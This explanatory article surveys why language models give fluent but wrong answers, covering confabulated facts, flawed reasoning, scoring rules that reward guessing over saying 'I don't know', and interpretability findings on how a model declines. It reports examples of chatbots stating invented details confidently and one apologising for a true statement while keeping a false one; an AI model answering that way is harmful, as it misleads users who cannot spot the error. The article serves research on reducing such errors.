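# Plausible but wrong outputs from language models

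## What counts as a convincing error

A large language model is a program that writes by predicting, one small piece at a time, how a text is likely to continue. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and people consult them about medicine, law, homework and household problems. Most of what the models write is fluent, but some of it is wrong, and the errors usually read as well as the rest. The popular word for these errors, "hallucination", describes some of them poorly and doesn't cover others.

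*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a paper on spotting false answers automatically, describes a model that was asked about the cancer drug sotorasib, which acts on a mutant protein called KRAS G12C. Given identical instructions, the model sometimes named this target and sometimes named KRAS G12D, a different mutation. This is **confabulation**, invented detail that fills a gap in what the model has learned or was given, with no sign of doubt. A reader can recognise a new case by picking out a specific detail, such as a name, figure or quotation, and asking what could have supplied it. If neither the prompt nor anything the model reliably learned could have, the detail is confabulated.

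*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) reprints an exchange in which ChatGPT was asked for the acceleration of a teddy bear at the highest point of its flight after being thrown into the air. ChatGPT correctly answered 9.8 metres per second squared downward, but said that no net force acts on the bear at that moment, which would mean it had no acceleration. A model is **right for the wrong reason** when its correct answer does not depend on the fact or reasoning that makes it correct. A bad explanation only hints at this, because the explanation a model writes may not describe what produced the answer. A better check is to change the deciding fact and see whether the answer changes with it.

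In the last example, from August 2020, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had a collaborator give GPT-3, then OpenAI's newest model, the opening of a story in which you want to serve dinner in the living room, but the dining table is wider than the doorway. In GPT-3's continuation, you have to remove the door, so you use your table saw to cut it in half and take away the top half. Marcus and Davis (2020), in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, point out that people tip the table on its side or take off its legs, and that a table saw is a bench tool that cannot cut a standing door. This is a **failure of practical sense**, meaning advice or action that overlooks an obvious physical or everyday condition. You can usually spot one by imagining yourself carrying out the advice. Telling someone to walk to a nearby car wash to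 get their car washed is the same kind of error, since the car has to get there.

### How a language model writes

The model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given all the tokens so far, it computes a score z for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The program then samples a token, meaning it draws one at random according to these probabilities. It adds the token to the text and repeats the calculation for the next position. The temperature, T, controls how random the sampling is. A high T makes the probabilities more equal, and as T approaches zero the program takes the top-scoring token every time.

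A puzzle in the survey by Song and colleagues shows how a guess can look like reasoning. John is the father of Paul, Luke of Tom, Sam of Joe, Paul of Ben, Tom of Mark and Joe of Max. Who is John's grandchild? The answer is Ben. One model gave Ben a probability of 0.33, Mark 0.32 and Max 0.31, which the survey rightly calls a random guess. Yet at temperature zero the program would print "Ben" on every run and appear to have followed the family tree. At temperature 1 it would print something else about two times in three, in an equally well-formed sentence. Temperature also mattered in the furniture example. GPT-3's answer at temperature zero was to saw the door in half, but at 0.7 the same prompt produced the sensible suggestion of taking the table apart.

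The probabilities come from training. In pretraining, the model predicts each next token in an enormous corpus of text, and the training procedure adjusts billions of internal numbers to make the actual next token more probable. The penalty at each step is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual token. Developers then tune the model in post-training by showing it examples of good answers and rewarding outputs that human raters prefer or that pass an automatic check.

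Many current models also write out a series of reasoning steps, called a chain of thought, before the answer. The program samples these steps in the same way as any other text. The model then conditions on them, so a useful intermediate result can improve the final answer and a false one can spoil it.

### Why the wording does not mark the truth

The pretraining penalty measures agreement with the corpus, not truth. The two often coincide, because the most common continuation for a well-documented fact is the true one. When they differ, the prose reads the same. Pharmacology texts name a drug's target in a flat declarative sentence, so a model learns to do the same. In the sotorasib example, the correct and incorrect sentences differ only in their last letter.

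The model's uncertainty is present in its output probabilities, and anyone who asks the same question ten times can see the answers vary. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* bases its method on this variation, which an ordinary user doesn't see because they get only one answer.

Language models sometimes put a true statement next to a false one in the same even tone. In early 2023, the computer scientist Ali Borji asked ChatGPT whether Jupiter is denser than Saturn. It answered that Jupiter is less dense, then correctly gave the densities as about 1.33 grams per cubic centimetre for Jupiter and 0.69 for Saturn, which contradicts its answer. When told of the contradiction, ChatGPT apologised for the true statement and didn't correct the false one (Borji, 2023, *A Categorical Archive of ChatGPT Failures*).

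Post-training could in principle make models more truthful, to the extent that whoever gives out the rewards can recognise the truth. Dan Klein, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of an AI company, is sceptical. He told Axios in *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) that these systems are "plausibility engines", and the article says their makers optimise for speed, user satisfaction, helpfulness and task completion. Axios also reports that obvious hallucinations may be getting rarer, which leaves errors that are harder to catch.

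A study of five chatbots suggests that tone seldom warns readers of an error. According to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*, the chatbots answered with consistent confidence and few caveats, and they declined only two of 250 medical questions. The researchers deliberately made their questions adversarial, which they concede may have inflated the share of bad answers (BMJ Future Health, 2026). This is a reason to doubt the figure of half, but it does much less to explain the chatbots' confidence.

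The harm from such an error depends on who reads it. *Black Box Warning*, a paper by infectious-disease clinicians, reproduces a tidy treatment plan that GPT-3.5 wrote for a patient with HIV and cryptococcal meningitis, a fungal infection around the brain. The plan called for antiretroviral drugs at once, although a randomised trial had found that starting them early raises mortality in such patients. A specialist would catch this error, but most other readers would miss it. A convincing error is one that tends to stay invisible, in the sense used by *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026). That paper counts a failure as visible if the user noticed and reacted, and as invisible if the output was wrong or inadequate but the user left satisfied, perhaps after thanking the chatbot.

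### "Hallucination" and "confabulation"

In computing, "hallucination" first referred to something useful. Eric Mjolsness used the word in his 1986 doctoral thesis, and in 1999 Simon Baker and Takeo Kanade published a "face hallucination" algorithm, which added plausible detail to blurred pictures of faces. In 2015 Andrej Karpathy applied the word to a small text-generating network that had made up a link in a citation. Two years later Google researchers used it for machine translations that had nothing to do with the source text. By 2021 Meta was warning that its chatbot BlenderBot 2 might hallucinate, or make "confident statements that are not true". Newspapers began using the word after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and the Cambridge Dictionary added the new sense in 2023. The word now describes a fault rather than a useful technique, but in both uses a program fills in plausible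 detail that its input does not contain.

Psychiatrists object to the term "hallucination" because it means a perception without a stimulus, and a language model perceives nothing. In *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023) propose "confabulation", the neurological term for producing false memories without intending to deceive. It occurs in dementia, after some brain injuries and in Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder most often linked to heavy drinking, and patients generally believe what they say. Smith and colleagues concede that the word is less familiar and less vivid. They also take the comparison much further than the choice of term requires, likening language models to a left brain hemisphere that has lost the moderating influence of the right.

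de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026), in *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, are more careful about where the likeness stops. They accept "confabulation" for text and keep "hallucination" for speech-recognition systems, which sometimes transcribe words from silence or noise. The resemblance, they argue, lies in observable behaviour: a gap, and something coherent that fills it. A language model has no memory of past episodes to lose and no faculty of self-monitoring that an injury could damage. They also draw a useful line around the term. A model that repeats a falsehood from its training data is misinformed, and they do not count that as confabulation.

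Other critics would drop both "hallucination" and "confabulation". In *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*, Pantsar and Fabry (2024) describe both as metaphors borrowed from talk about the human mind, for errors that arise from probabilistic patterns in training data. The philosophers Hicks, Humphries and Slater prefer "bullshit" in Harry Frankfurt's technical sense, speech that is indifferent to whether it is true. Their objection to "confabulation" has some merit. In a patient, the word describes the breakdown of a memory that used to work, whereas a model that makes up a drug target is running the same procedure it runs when it gets one right. The term is still useful because it describes filling a gap without implying perception or deceit.

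Technical papers now use "confabulation" more narrowly. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* reserves the term for claims that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed (the number that starts the sampling). *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* likewise looks for incompatible answers across repeated runs. That criterion is easy to measure, but it misses inventions that a model repeats every time, and it can't be applied to incidents where nobody ran the question twice. The wider definition, invented detail that fills a gap, covers both cases.

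Researchers also classify errors by what they contradict. An **intrinsic** error contradicts the prompt, including any document the user supplied, and an **extrinsic** error contradicts facts about the world. The wrong drug target is extrinsic, as nothing in the question rules it out. A later version of GPT-3 made an intrinsic error when Davis and Marcus gave it a prompt about a photograph showing, among others, Gustav Klimt and Andy Warhol. The prompt stated that Klimt died in 1918 and that Warhol was born in 1928. GPT-3 concluded that the photograph dated from 1928 or later, although those dates make such a photograph impossible. An output can also be true but unfaithful to its source, as when a summary silently corrects a mistake in the original. Neither label describes the sawn door well, because it is a bad plan that contradicts nothing in the prompt and asserts no false fact about the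 world.

### Collecting failures

The table and the saw come from a list of 157 tests, of which Marcus and Davis graded 71 as successes, 70 as failures and 16 as flawed. They rightly called these numbers "essentially meaningless", because they had designed the prompts to be hard and had tried them beforehand on a game that ran on a version of GPT-3, discarding the ones it handled reasonably without keeping a record. The list supported their essay in MIT Technology Review, *GPT-3, Bloviator*, which argued that the model had a poor grasp of reality. The same model provided evidence for the opposite view when someone else chose the questions. *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, ran Marcus's older examples of failure through GPT-3. The model coped with all of them, and the post concluded that Marcus was wrong.

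In 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander took six prompts that GPT-3 had failed and tried them on a newer version, which got four right. Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, replied that someone who retests only past failures can detect improvement but never deterioration. They ran 80 examples themselves and found that successes had risen from 45 to 50 per cent. The newer version now moved the table through the doorway sideways, but it answered five to a sum about frogs on a log that GPT-3 had correctly answered as seven in 2020. Sampling alone would also produce some apparent progress, because a program that answers partly by chance will do better on a second try at the questions it missed.

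Developers may also repair the famous examples. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3?* (2022), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, describes a question about a spurious correlation that once got nonsense about krill prices and later got the same sensible reply every time. This doesn't prove tampering, since a better model might do the same. But once a failure is famous, a good answer to the same question is weak evidence of how well the model handles similar, unpublished ones.

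Borji's 2023 archive was broader, with eleven categories including reasoning, factual errors, mathematics, coding and bias. He took his examples mainly from Twitter, said that he had selected the categories arbitrarily, and warned that newer versions might already have fixed some of the failures. A few entries depend on the grader's judgment. When ChatGPT said that shooting one of five birds off a branch leaves four, Borji marked it wrong because the others would fly away, though a schoolteacher might have accepted either answer.

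Song and colleagues set out in 2026 to bring order to the many studies that had followed. Their survey sorts failures along two axes. One is the type of reasoning: informal (everyday and social judgement), formal (logic, arithmetic, code) and embodied (anything that depends on how physical objects behave, whether the model meets them in text, in images or through a robot). The other is the type of failure:

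- *Fundamental* failures are intrinsic to the architecture and show up across many tasks. An example is the "reversal curse": GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son.
- *Application-specific limitations* belong to a particular domain, such as predicting what someone with a false belief will do.
- *Robustness issues* appear when a trivial change, such as a renamed variable or reordered options, alters the result.

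The survey is a large advance on a list of anecdotes because many of its entries rest on systematic experiments with controlled variations. It calls its categories mutually exclusive, yet it describes cognitive biases as fundamental failures that also show up as robustness problems. It acknowledges that the literature, and so the survey, may over-represent some kinds of failure. Its coverage of convincing errors is also uneven. Failures of practical sense fit under embodied reasoning, while hallucination gets a short appendix that treats it as a problem outside reasoning. Right answers with wrong reasons have no heading, and the teddy bear example appears under simple physics.

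The label "fundamental" also raises a harder problem, because it attributes a failure to the model's architecture, and a wrong answer alone does not reveal its cause. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* stresses that similar symptoms can have different origins, and it distinguishes arbitrary guesses from errors learned from bad data, falsehoods told in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning. Explaining a convincing error therefore requires working out how much the model's architecture, its training data, what training rewarded, and the wording of the question each contributed.

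## Invented birthdays: why models guess at rare facts

For *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the open-source model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author and a computer scientist at OpenAI. They told the model to reply with a day and month if it knew the date. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong because Kalai's birthday is in the autumn.

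They also asked three chatbots, none of which searched the web, for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT gave "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", from Carnegie Mellon in 2002. DeepSeek gave "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning", from Harvard in 2005, and Meta's Llama gave "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games", from MIT in 2007. The real title is *Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning*, from Carnegie Mellon in 2001. ChatGPT's invented title is the hardest to doubt because the university was right and the year was off by only one.

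Kalai and colleagues explain such answers in two steps. They prove that pretraining pushes a model towards guessing at rare facts, even if every sentence in the training text is true. They then argue that the guessing survives post-training because the tests developers use to judge their models reward it. This second step is a claim about incentives, so it needs a different kind of evidence from the mathematical first step.

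### From writing to sorting

The proof compares writing true statements with an easier task, which is sorting statements into true and false. If a model's own probabilities can't separate the two, some of what it writes must be false. Leaving prompts aside at first, the ingredients are:

- X, a finite set of plausible texts, which divides into the valid texts V and the errors E. The symbols |V| and |E| stand for the number of texts in each. "I don't know" counts as valid.
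- p, the probability distribution of the training text. All of this text is valid, so p(E) = 0.
- q, the probability distribution that the model has learned. The model's error rate is err = q(E), the probability that a text it writes is an error.

Now imagine a test called "is it valid?" On each trial, someone tosses a fair coin. On heads they draw a text from p, and the right label is "valid". On tails they pick one of the errors in E, each with equal probability, and the right label is "error". Any language model can take this test, because it assigns a probability to every text. The rule is to label a text x valid if q(x) is above 1/|E|, and an error otherwise. Call the share of wrong labels err_iiv. The theorem is

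err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, is |q(T) − p(T)|, where T is the set of texts whose probability under the model is above the threshold. It measures how much the total probability the model gives these texts differs from their total probability in the training text.

The proof splits the texts at the threshold. The coin-toss test produces each error above the threshold with probability 1/(2|E|), but the model writes each with a probability above 1/|E|. These errors therefore add at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv. B is the set of texts at or below the threshold. The classifier's mistakes in B are the valid texts, which the test produces with total probability p(B)/2. The model's total probability for B differs from p(B) by at most δ. At most |V|/|E| of that total goes to valid texts, because there are only |V| of them and each gets at most 1/|E|. The rest, at least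 p(B) − δ − |V|/|E|, goes to errors. Adding the two parts gives the bound.

If we ignore leap years and, for now, the answer "I don't know", a question about a person's birthday has one valid answer and 364 errors, so the threshold is 1/364. If the birthday never appears in the training text, a model with no other evidence gives every date a probability of 1/365. This is just below the threshold, so the classifier labels every date an error. It is right when the coin lands tails and wrong when it lands heads, so err_iiv is 1/2. No date clears the threshold, so T is empty and δ is zero. The bound is therefore 2 × 1/2 − 1/364, or 0.99725, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 0.99726. Counting "I don't know" as a second valid answer doubles the subtracted term and lowers the bound to 0.9945.

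The same calculation gives a bound of about zero for Albert Einstein's birthday, which appears so often that a model puts nearly all its probability on the right date and the classifier makes almost no mistakes. The same is true of spelling, because it follows patterns that a model can learn. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post that accompanied the paper, illustrates the difference between spelling and rare birthdays with photographs of pets. With enough labelled pictures, a program can learn to tell cats from dogs, but no number of pictures would teach it to predict each animal's birthday.

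### What calibration has to do with it

A model that always says "I don't know" never states a falsehood, so it is an obvious counterexample to any claim that models must make errors. Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech, a co-author of the paper, raises this example in his talk on it, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. The theorem still holds because of δ. For this model, T contains only the text "I don't know", which has a probability of 1. If the training text usually states people's birthdays, that reply has a probability near zero there, so δ is close to 1 and cancels the rest of the bound.

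Pretraining does not produce such a model, because it would predict text badly. To make this precise, Kalai and colleagues consider multiplying the model's probability for every text in T by a factor s, then rescaling so that all the probabilities still add up to 1. At s = 1, the slope of the average pretraining penalty with respect to s is q(T) − p(T), whose absolute value is δ. If δ isn't zero, a small change to s in one direction lowers the penalty, so training hasn't yet minimized it. Any model flexible enough to make this adjustment should end up with a small δ.

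A small δ is a weak form of calibration, the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. It is much weaker than accuracy, since even a model that gave every possible text the same probability would have a δ of zero. OpenAI's published charts for GPT-4 give some direct evidence that pretraining produces calibration. The base model, which had only been pretrained, was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but calibration got worse after reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards good outputs.

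The practical force of the bound is therefore limited to base models, and Kalai and colleagues reject the common claim that hallucinations are inevitable. They point out that anyone could build a system from a fixed list of questions and answers plus a calculator, and have it say "I don't know" to everything else. It would make no errors and would be badly calibrated in their sense. (Other researchers have proved theorems of inevitability under different definitions.)

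The errors come from facts that the training text doesn't settle. Calibration alone doesn't cause them, although the title of Kalai and Vempala's earlier paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, suggests that it does. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) give the example of a perfect model, with q equal to p, which is perfectly calibrated and makes no errors. Calibration only prevents a model from avoiding errors by always abstaining.

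### Counting the facts seen once

Turning the bound into a prediction requires knowing how many such facts there are. Nobody can count the birthdays missing from a corpus, but their number can be estimated with a statistical method that originated with Alan Turing and that I. J. Good published in 1953.

If we remove a random statement from a corpus containing a large number N of statements about birthdays, that person's birthday disappears from the corpus if and only if the statement was its only mention. The share of statements that are sole mentions therefore estimates how often a new statement from the same source would be about someone whose birthday isn't in the corpus. Statisticians call this the Good-Turing estimate of the missing mass, the total probability of everything the sample missed. Kalai and colleagues call the share the **singleton rate**, sr. It is the number of questions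 that the training data answers exactly once, divided by N, where "I don't know" doesn't count as an answer.

If the singleton rate for birthdays is 20 per cent, then about 20 per cent of new birthday questions from the same distribution will be about people the model has learned nothing about. If it answers those questions, it will be wrong 364 times in 365. A base model should therefore get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong.

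In the proof, even a model that memorises every birthday in the corpus, including those mentioned only once, still errs at this rate on people missing from the corpus. The singletons are used to estimate how many people are missing. If a real model also forgets facts it saw once, its error rate will be higher.

The full theorem holds with a probability of at least 99 per cent:

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

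Here |E| is the number of wrong answers to a question, or the smallest such number if questions differ. With a singleton rate of 20 per cent, 364 wrong dates, a δ of zero and a hundred million training examples, the guaranteed minimum error rate is 18 per cent. With a million examples, the term in N is much larger and the minimum drops below 8 per cent. Kalai and colleagues also prove that the bound is close to the best possible. With a hundred million examples, a calibrated model's error rate need not be more than a little over 20 per cent.

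One step in the proof shows why better training methods don't help. The model's guesses about people absent from the corpus cannot depend on their true birthdays, so we can treat those birthdays as if they were drawn at random after training, when no learning method could have predicted them.

### Assumptions, tests and objections

The theorem about singletons assumes a simplified world in which facts are random and unrelated, each fact can be written in only one way, the training text contains no falsehoods, and the questions come from the same distribution as the training data. Kalai and colleagues argue that relaxing most of these assumptions would make errors more common. That seems right for falsehoods in the training text, but it is less clear for randomness, because many real facts can be partly inferred from others. For example, a model that has never seen someone's native language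 stated can do well by guessing from their country.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the predicted relationship by controlling how often each fact appeared. They first trained bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before. The data were 10,000 film facts, each listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. As the share of facts seen once rose from zero to 100 per cent, the share of false statements rose in a roughly straight line from zero to about 50 per cent. The slope was half what the singleton rate alone would suggest. This is consistent with the theorem, which subtracts miscalibration, because miscalibration rose too.

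They then fine-tuned small, older language models on 10,000 invented biographies. When they repeated 5 per cent of the training examples ten times towards the end of training, one of them, T5-Small, produced about 40 per cent fewer false statements. The repetition made the model overconfident about those examples, so it less often generated facts it had barely learned. This is good evidence that training frequency and calibration both matter, but the remedy is unreliable. In two versions of GPT-2, late repetition increased hallucination, and early repetition reduced it by only 8 to 10 per cent. The journal lists the paper's reviewers as A.K. of OpenAI and S.S.V. of Georgia Tech, evidently Kalai and Vempala, who were not sceptics.

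The theory explains the birthdays better than it explains the dissertation titles. People mention a publication many times, on web pages, in CVs and in other publications, so the singleton rate for publications should be low. Yet models are notorious for inventing references. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues acknowledge this in the Nature version of their paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), and suggest that the cause may be a poor model, one that represents the relevant facts badly even though the data contain them.

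The general bound also covers poor models, because they too fail the "is it valid?" test. The 2025 paper illustrates this with a question about how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK. In ten separate trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered two or three. It receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, which makes the letters harder to count. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and counted one. But "poor model" is a broad category, and attributing invented references to it doesn't explain why the model failed to separate real titles from false ones.

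Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, raise a more technical objection about what drives the errors. Within the framework of the 2024 paper, they show that giving up calibration helps a model avoid hallucinating only if it also stops producing statements that were not in its training data. They call the probability of such statements innovation. A model that hallucinates is always innovating, and a model that innovates will hallucinate with high probability. They also show that a larger corpus alone does not prevent hallucination as long as the model keeps innovating.

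The result depends on a strong assumption from the original framework, that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. This is reasonable for strangers' birthdays but fails for arithmetic, where a model that has learned to add can write a correct sum that no one has written before. The 2025 version of the theory handles this difference better because its classification test separates patterns a model can learn from facts it can't.

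### Why the guessing survives post-training

Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know" when asked for a stranger's birthday, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of marking tests discourages this. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and an abstention both earn zero. If a model's best answer has probability c of being right, giving it earns c points on average, so guessing is never worse than abstaining. A model that guesses 365 unknown birthdays would earn about one point on average, and its score wouldn't reflect the 364 or so false dates it also gave.

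*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) adds that on multiple-choice tests, guessing is strictly better than not answering, even for a model that knows nothing. But when the model must write its own answer, guessing helps only if it has some relevant information. A random date might be right, but a randomly invented dissertation title almost certainly won't be. Right-or-wrong marking therefore barely rewards inventing a title, but it doesn't discourage it either.

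Kalai and colleagues looked at ten benchmarks from prominent leaderboards, including GPQA (graduate-level science questions), SWE-bench (software repairs) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from dozens of fields). Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which an unhelpful reply may get 3 or 4, while a fair answer with factual errors may get 5 or 6.

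Accuracy scores don't show how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6 per cent correctly and its GPT-5-mini only 16.0 per cent. But o4-mini answered 76.8 per cent wrongly, compared with 20.8 per cent for GPT-5-mini, which declined to answer most of the questions.

When the prompt told both models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini moved slightly ahead, with 21.8 per cent of its answers correct against the other model's 20.2 per cent. Its wrong answers rose to 76.7 per cent. Its abstentions fell by about 62 percentage points while its correct answers rose by only about 6, which suggests that fewer than one in ten of those guesses was right and that declining had been sensible.

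None of this proves that benchmarks caused the guessing, and OpenAI accepts in its own post that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. The argument is that developers consider benchmark scores when choosing data, methods and finished models, so methods that reduce guessing seem to make models worse. That is plausible, but OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it abstains often and scores lower on accuracy as a result.

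### Setting a price on errors

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose starts from an old idea in examinations, negative marking. Choose a threshold t between 0 and 1. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. A model that is right with probability c then expects to earn

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

from answering. Multiplying by 1 − t, which is positive, gives c(1 − t) − (1 − c)t, and this simplifies to c − t. Answering beats abstaining exactly when c is greater than t.

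At t = 0.5 the penalty is 1 point, at 0.75 it is 3 (misprinted as 2 in the preprint), and at 0.9 it is 9. A model that is 80 per cent sure of an answer can expect 0.6 points at the first threshold and 0.2 at the second, so it should answer. At the third it can expect to lose 1 point, so it should abstain. Guessing a birthday at random loses points on average at all three thresholds. The Nature version mostly uses an equivalent scheme that gives t points for abstaining and none for a wrong answer.

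India's JEE entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT have used penalties of this kind. Kalai and colleagues add that mainstream benchmarks should adopt them, because developers can ignore a separate hallucination test. They also want each question to state its penalty, which makes it what they call an **open-rubric** question. If the penalty is hidden, a model that often declines to answer will score best under one scheme and a model that rarely declines will score best under another, and no scheme will be right for every use. Stating the penalty means a single model can be best under every scheme by adjusting how readily it answers.

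### The open-rubric experiment

In the Nature version, the researchers test whether open rubrics would make a method for reducing hallucination look worth adopting. In February 2026 they ran all of SimpleQA on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The notes published with the code, *Reproducing the experiments for the paper "Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivises hallucinations"*, list GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-5.

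The method was a simple consistency check. The model answered each question twice and judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, the reply was the first answer, and otherwise it was "I don't know". The researchers compared this with the model's ordinary answers, first to the question alone and then to the question with a scoring rule attached. They used penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. GPT-4.1 marked the answers.

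The table gives the average score per question, first without the check and then with it.

| Model | Bare question, no penalty | Bare question, penalty 1 | Rule stated, no penalty | Rule stated, penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
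| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The first column scores models the way most leaderboards do, and there the check lowers every model's score even though it reduces errors. A developer who cared about that score would drop the check. The check raises every model's score in the other three columns.

The second column shows that a penalty reverses the incentive even if the model isn't told about it. Telling the models the rule raised their ordinary scores at penalty 1, from 0.05 to 0.18 for GPT-5 and from 0.02 to 0.22 for Grok 4, because they then abstained more often.

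The third column is weaker evidence than it looks. With no penalty for wrong answers, the model has no reason to abstain, so the researchers replaced the consistency check with a step in which the model picked the better of its two answers. The small gains in that column come from this step, which doesn't allow abstaining, so they don't show that the original check would have helped.

At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, which is worse than if they had answered "I don't know" all 4,326 times. They did respond to the stated penalty, but not nearly enough. The experiment shows which method a scoring rule would favour, but not whether developers would adopt the rule. It also involved no training, so it doesn't show how a model trained under the rule would behave.

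### Do models act on a stated penalty?

The remedy assumes that models can adjust their caution to the stakes. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found little sign that they can. They gave a range of models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2, questions from three benchmarks and varied the stated penalty for an error from 0.1 to 100 points. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99 per cent sure. The models still answered almost every question, and telling them to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made hardly any difference.

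Wang and colleagues then made the decision for the models by applying the threshold rule to each model's stated confidence. For penalties of 10 or more on Humanity's Last Exam, this raised GPT-5-mini's score from −0.54 to −0.09, on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. They conclude that models have useful information about their own uncertainty but fail to act on it. However, stated confidence on that benchmark was badly inflated, which is one reason the score stayed negative.

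This seems to conflict with the Nature experiment, where models abstained more often as the threshold rose in all cases but one. The two studies used different models, questions and wording, and either result could depend on those choices. In both studies, models answered far too often when errors were heavily penalized.

Confidence does seem to influence whether a model answers. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that GPT-4o, given the option to abstain but no confidence threshold, abstained more often when its confidence was low. It switched from mostly abstaining to mostly answering at a confidence of about 77 per cent. That confidence was measured from the model's output probabilities after a correction, whereas Wang and colleagues relied on models' self-reports. A model might well have a default level of caution that it can't adjust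 on request.

Training may be able to supply the missing skill, but results differ by method. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that a model trained on the threshold prompt from Kalai and colleagues ignored the threshold. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports finer control with another method.

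Kalai and colleagues concede that real users rarely state a confidence threshold, so tests without one are closer to ordinary use. They also accept that sorting answers into correct, wrong and abstained leaves out hedges such as "sometime in autumn", which would have been a helpful reply about Kalai's birthday if the model had known the season. They argue that web search will not fully solve the problem, because some questions have no findable answer and right-or-wrong marking still rewards guessing when a search fails.

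Wei Xing, an assistant professor, objects in an essay on ScienceAlert that the incentives go well beyond benchmarks. He argues that users want a confident answer to every question, and that working out whether a model is sure enough to answer takes extra computing that companies would rather not pay for. OpenAI's post partly answers the point about computing by arguing that knowing one's limits can be easier than knowing the answer. For example, a small model that has learned no Māori can decline a question in Māori. That works when a model lacks a whole subject. For a single doubtful birthday, Xing is right that caution takes more computing, because the consistency check in the Nature experiment needed two answers and a judgement where an ordinary chatbot gives one answer.

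## Unknown names: how models answer, decline and are scored

A chatbot that declines a question usually does so from its first words, without generating a second answer to compare. Something in its computation must therefore distinguish questions it can answer from those it can't. In 2025 Anthropic researchers looked for this mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, and described it in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, published on their research site, the Transformer Circuits Thread.

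The researchers tested the model with Michael Batkin, a name it didn't recognise. When given "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" as plain text to continue, the model wrote "Pickleball". The name of a sport had to come next and the model had no information about Batkin, so it guessed, as base models do with a stranger's birthday. When the researchers asked the same thing as a user would ask a chatbot, the model apologised and declined to name a sport.

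### A default to decline

The researchers' method breaks the model's internal activity down into features, patterns that tend to appear with a recognisable concept, such as a sport or a first name. An attribution graph then estimates how much each feature raised or lowered the activity of other features and the score of the next token.

On the Batkin question, features for sports pushed the model towards naming a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features outweighed them. Features that respond to almost any conversation between a user and an assistant activate this group directly, so the model is inclined to decline by default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthened that inclination.

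When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for Jordan activate others that represent a known person or a known answer. These suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model says "Basketball". *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic's plain-language summary, calls it counter-intuitive that the model declines by default. The pickleball answer suggests that this default comes from post-training, since it was absent when the model was just continuing text.

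To test the graph, the researchers changed the features by hand. When they boosted the "known answer" features on the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they suppressed the same features on the Jordan question, the model sometimes answered "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

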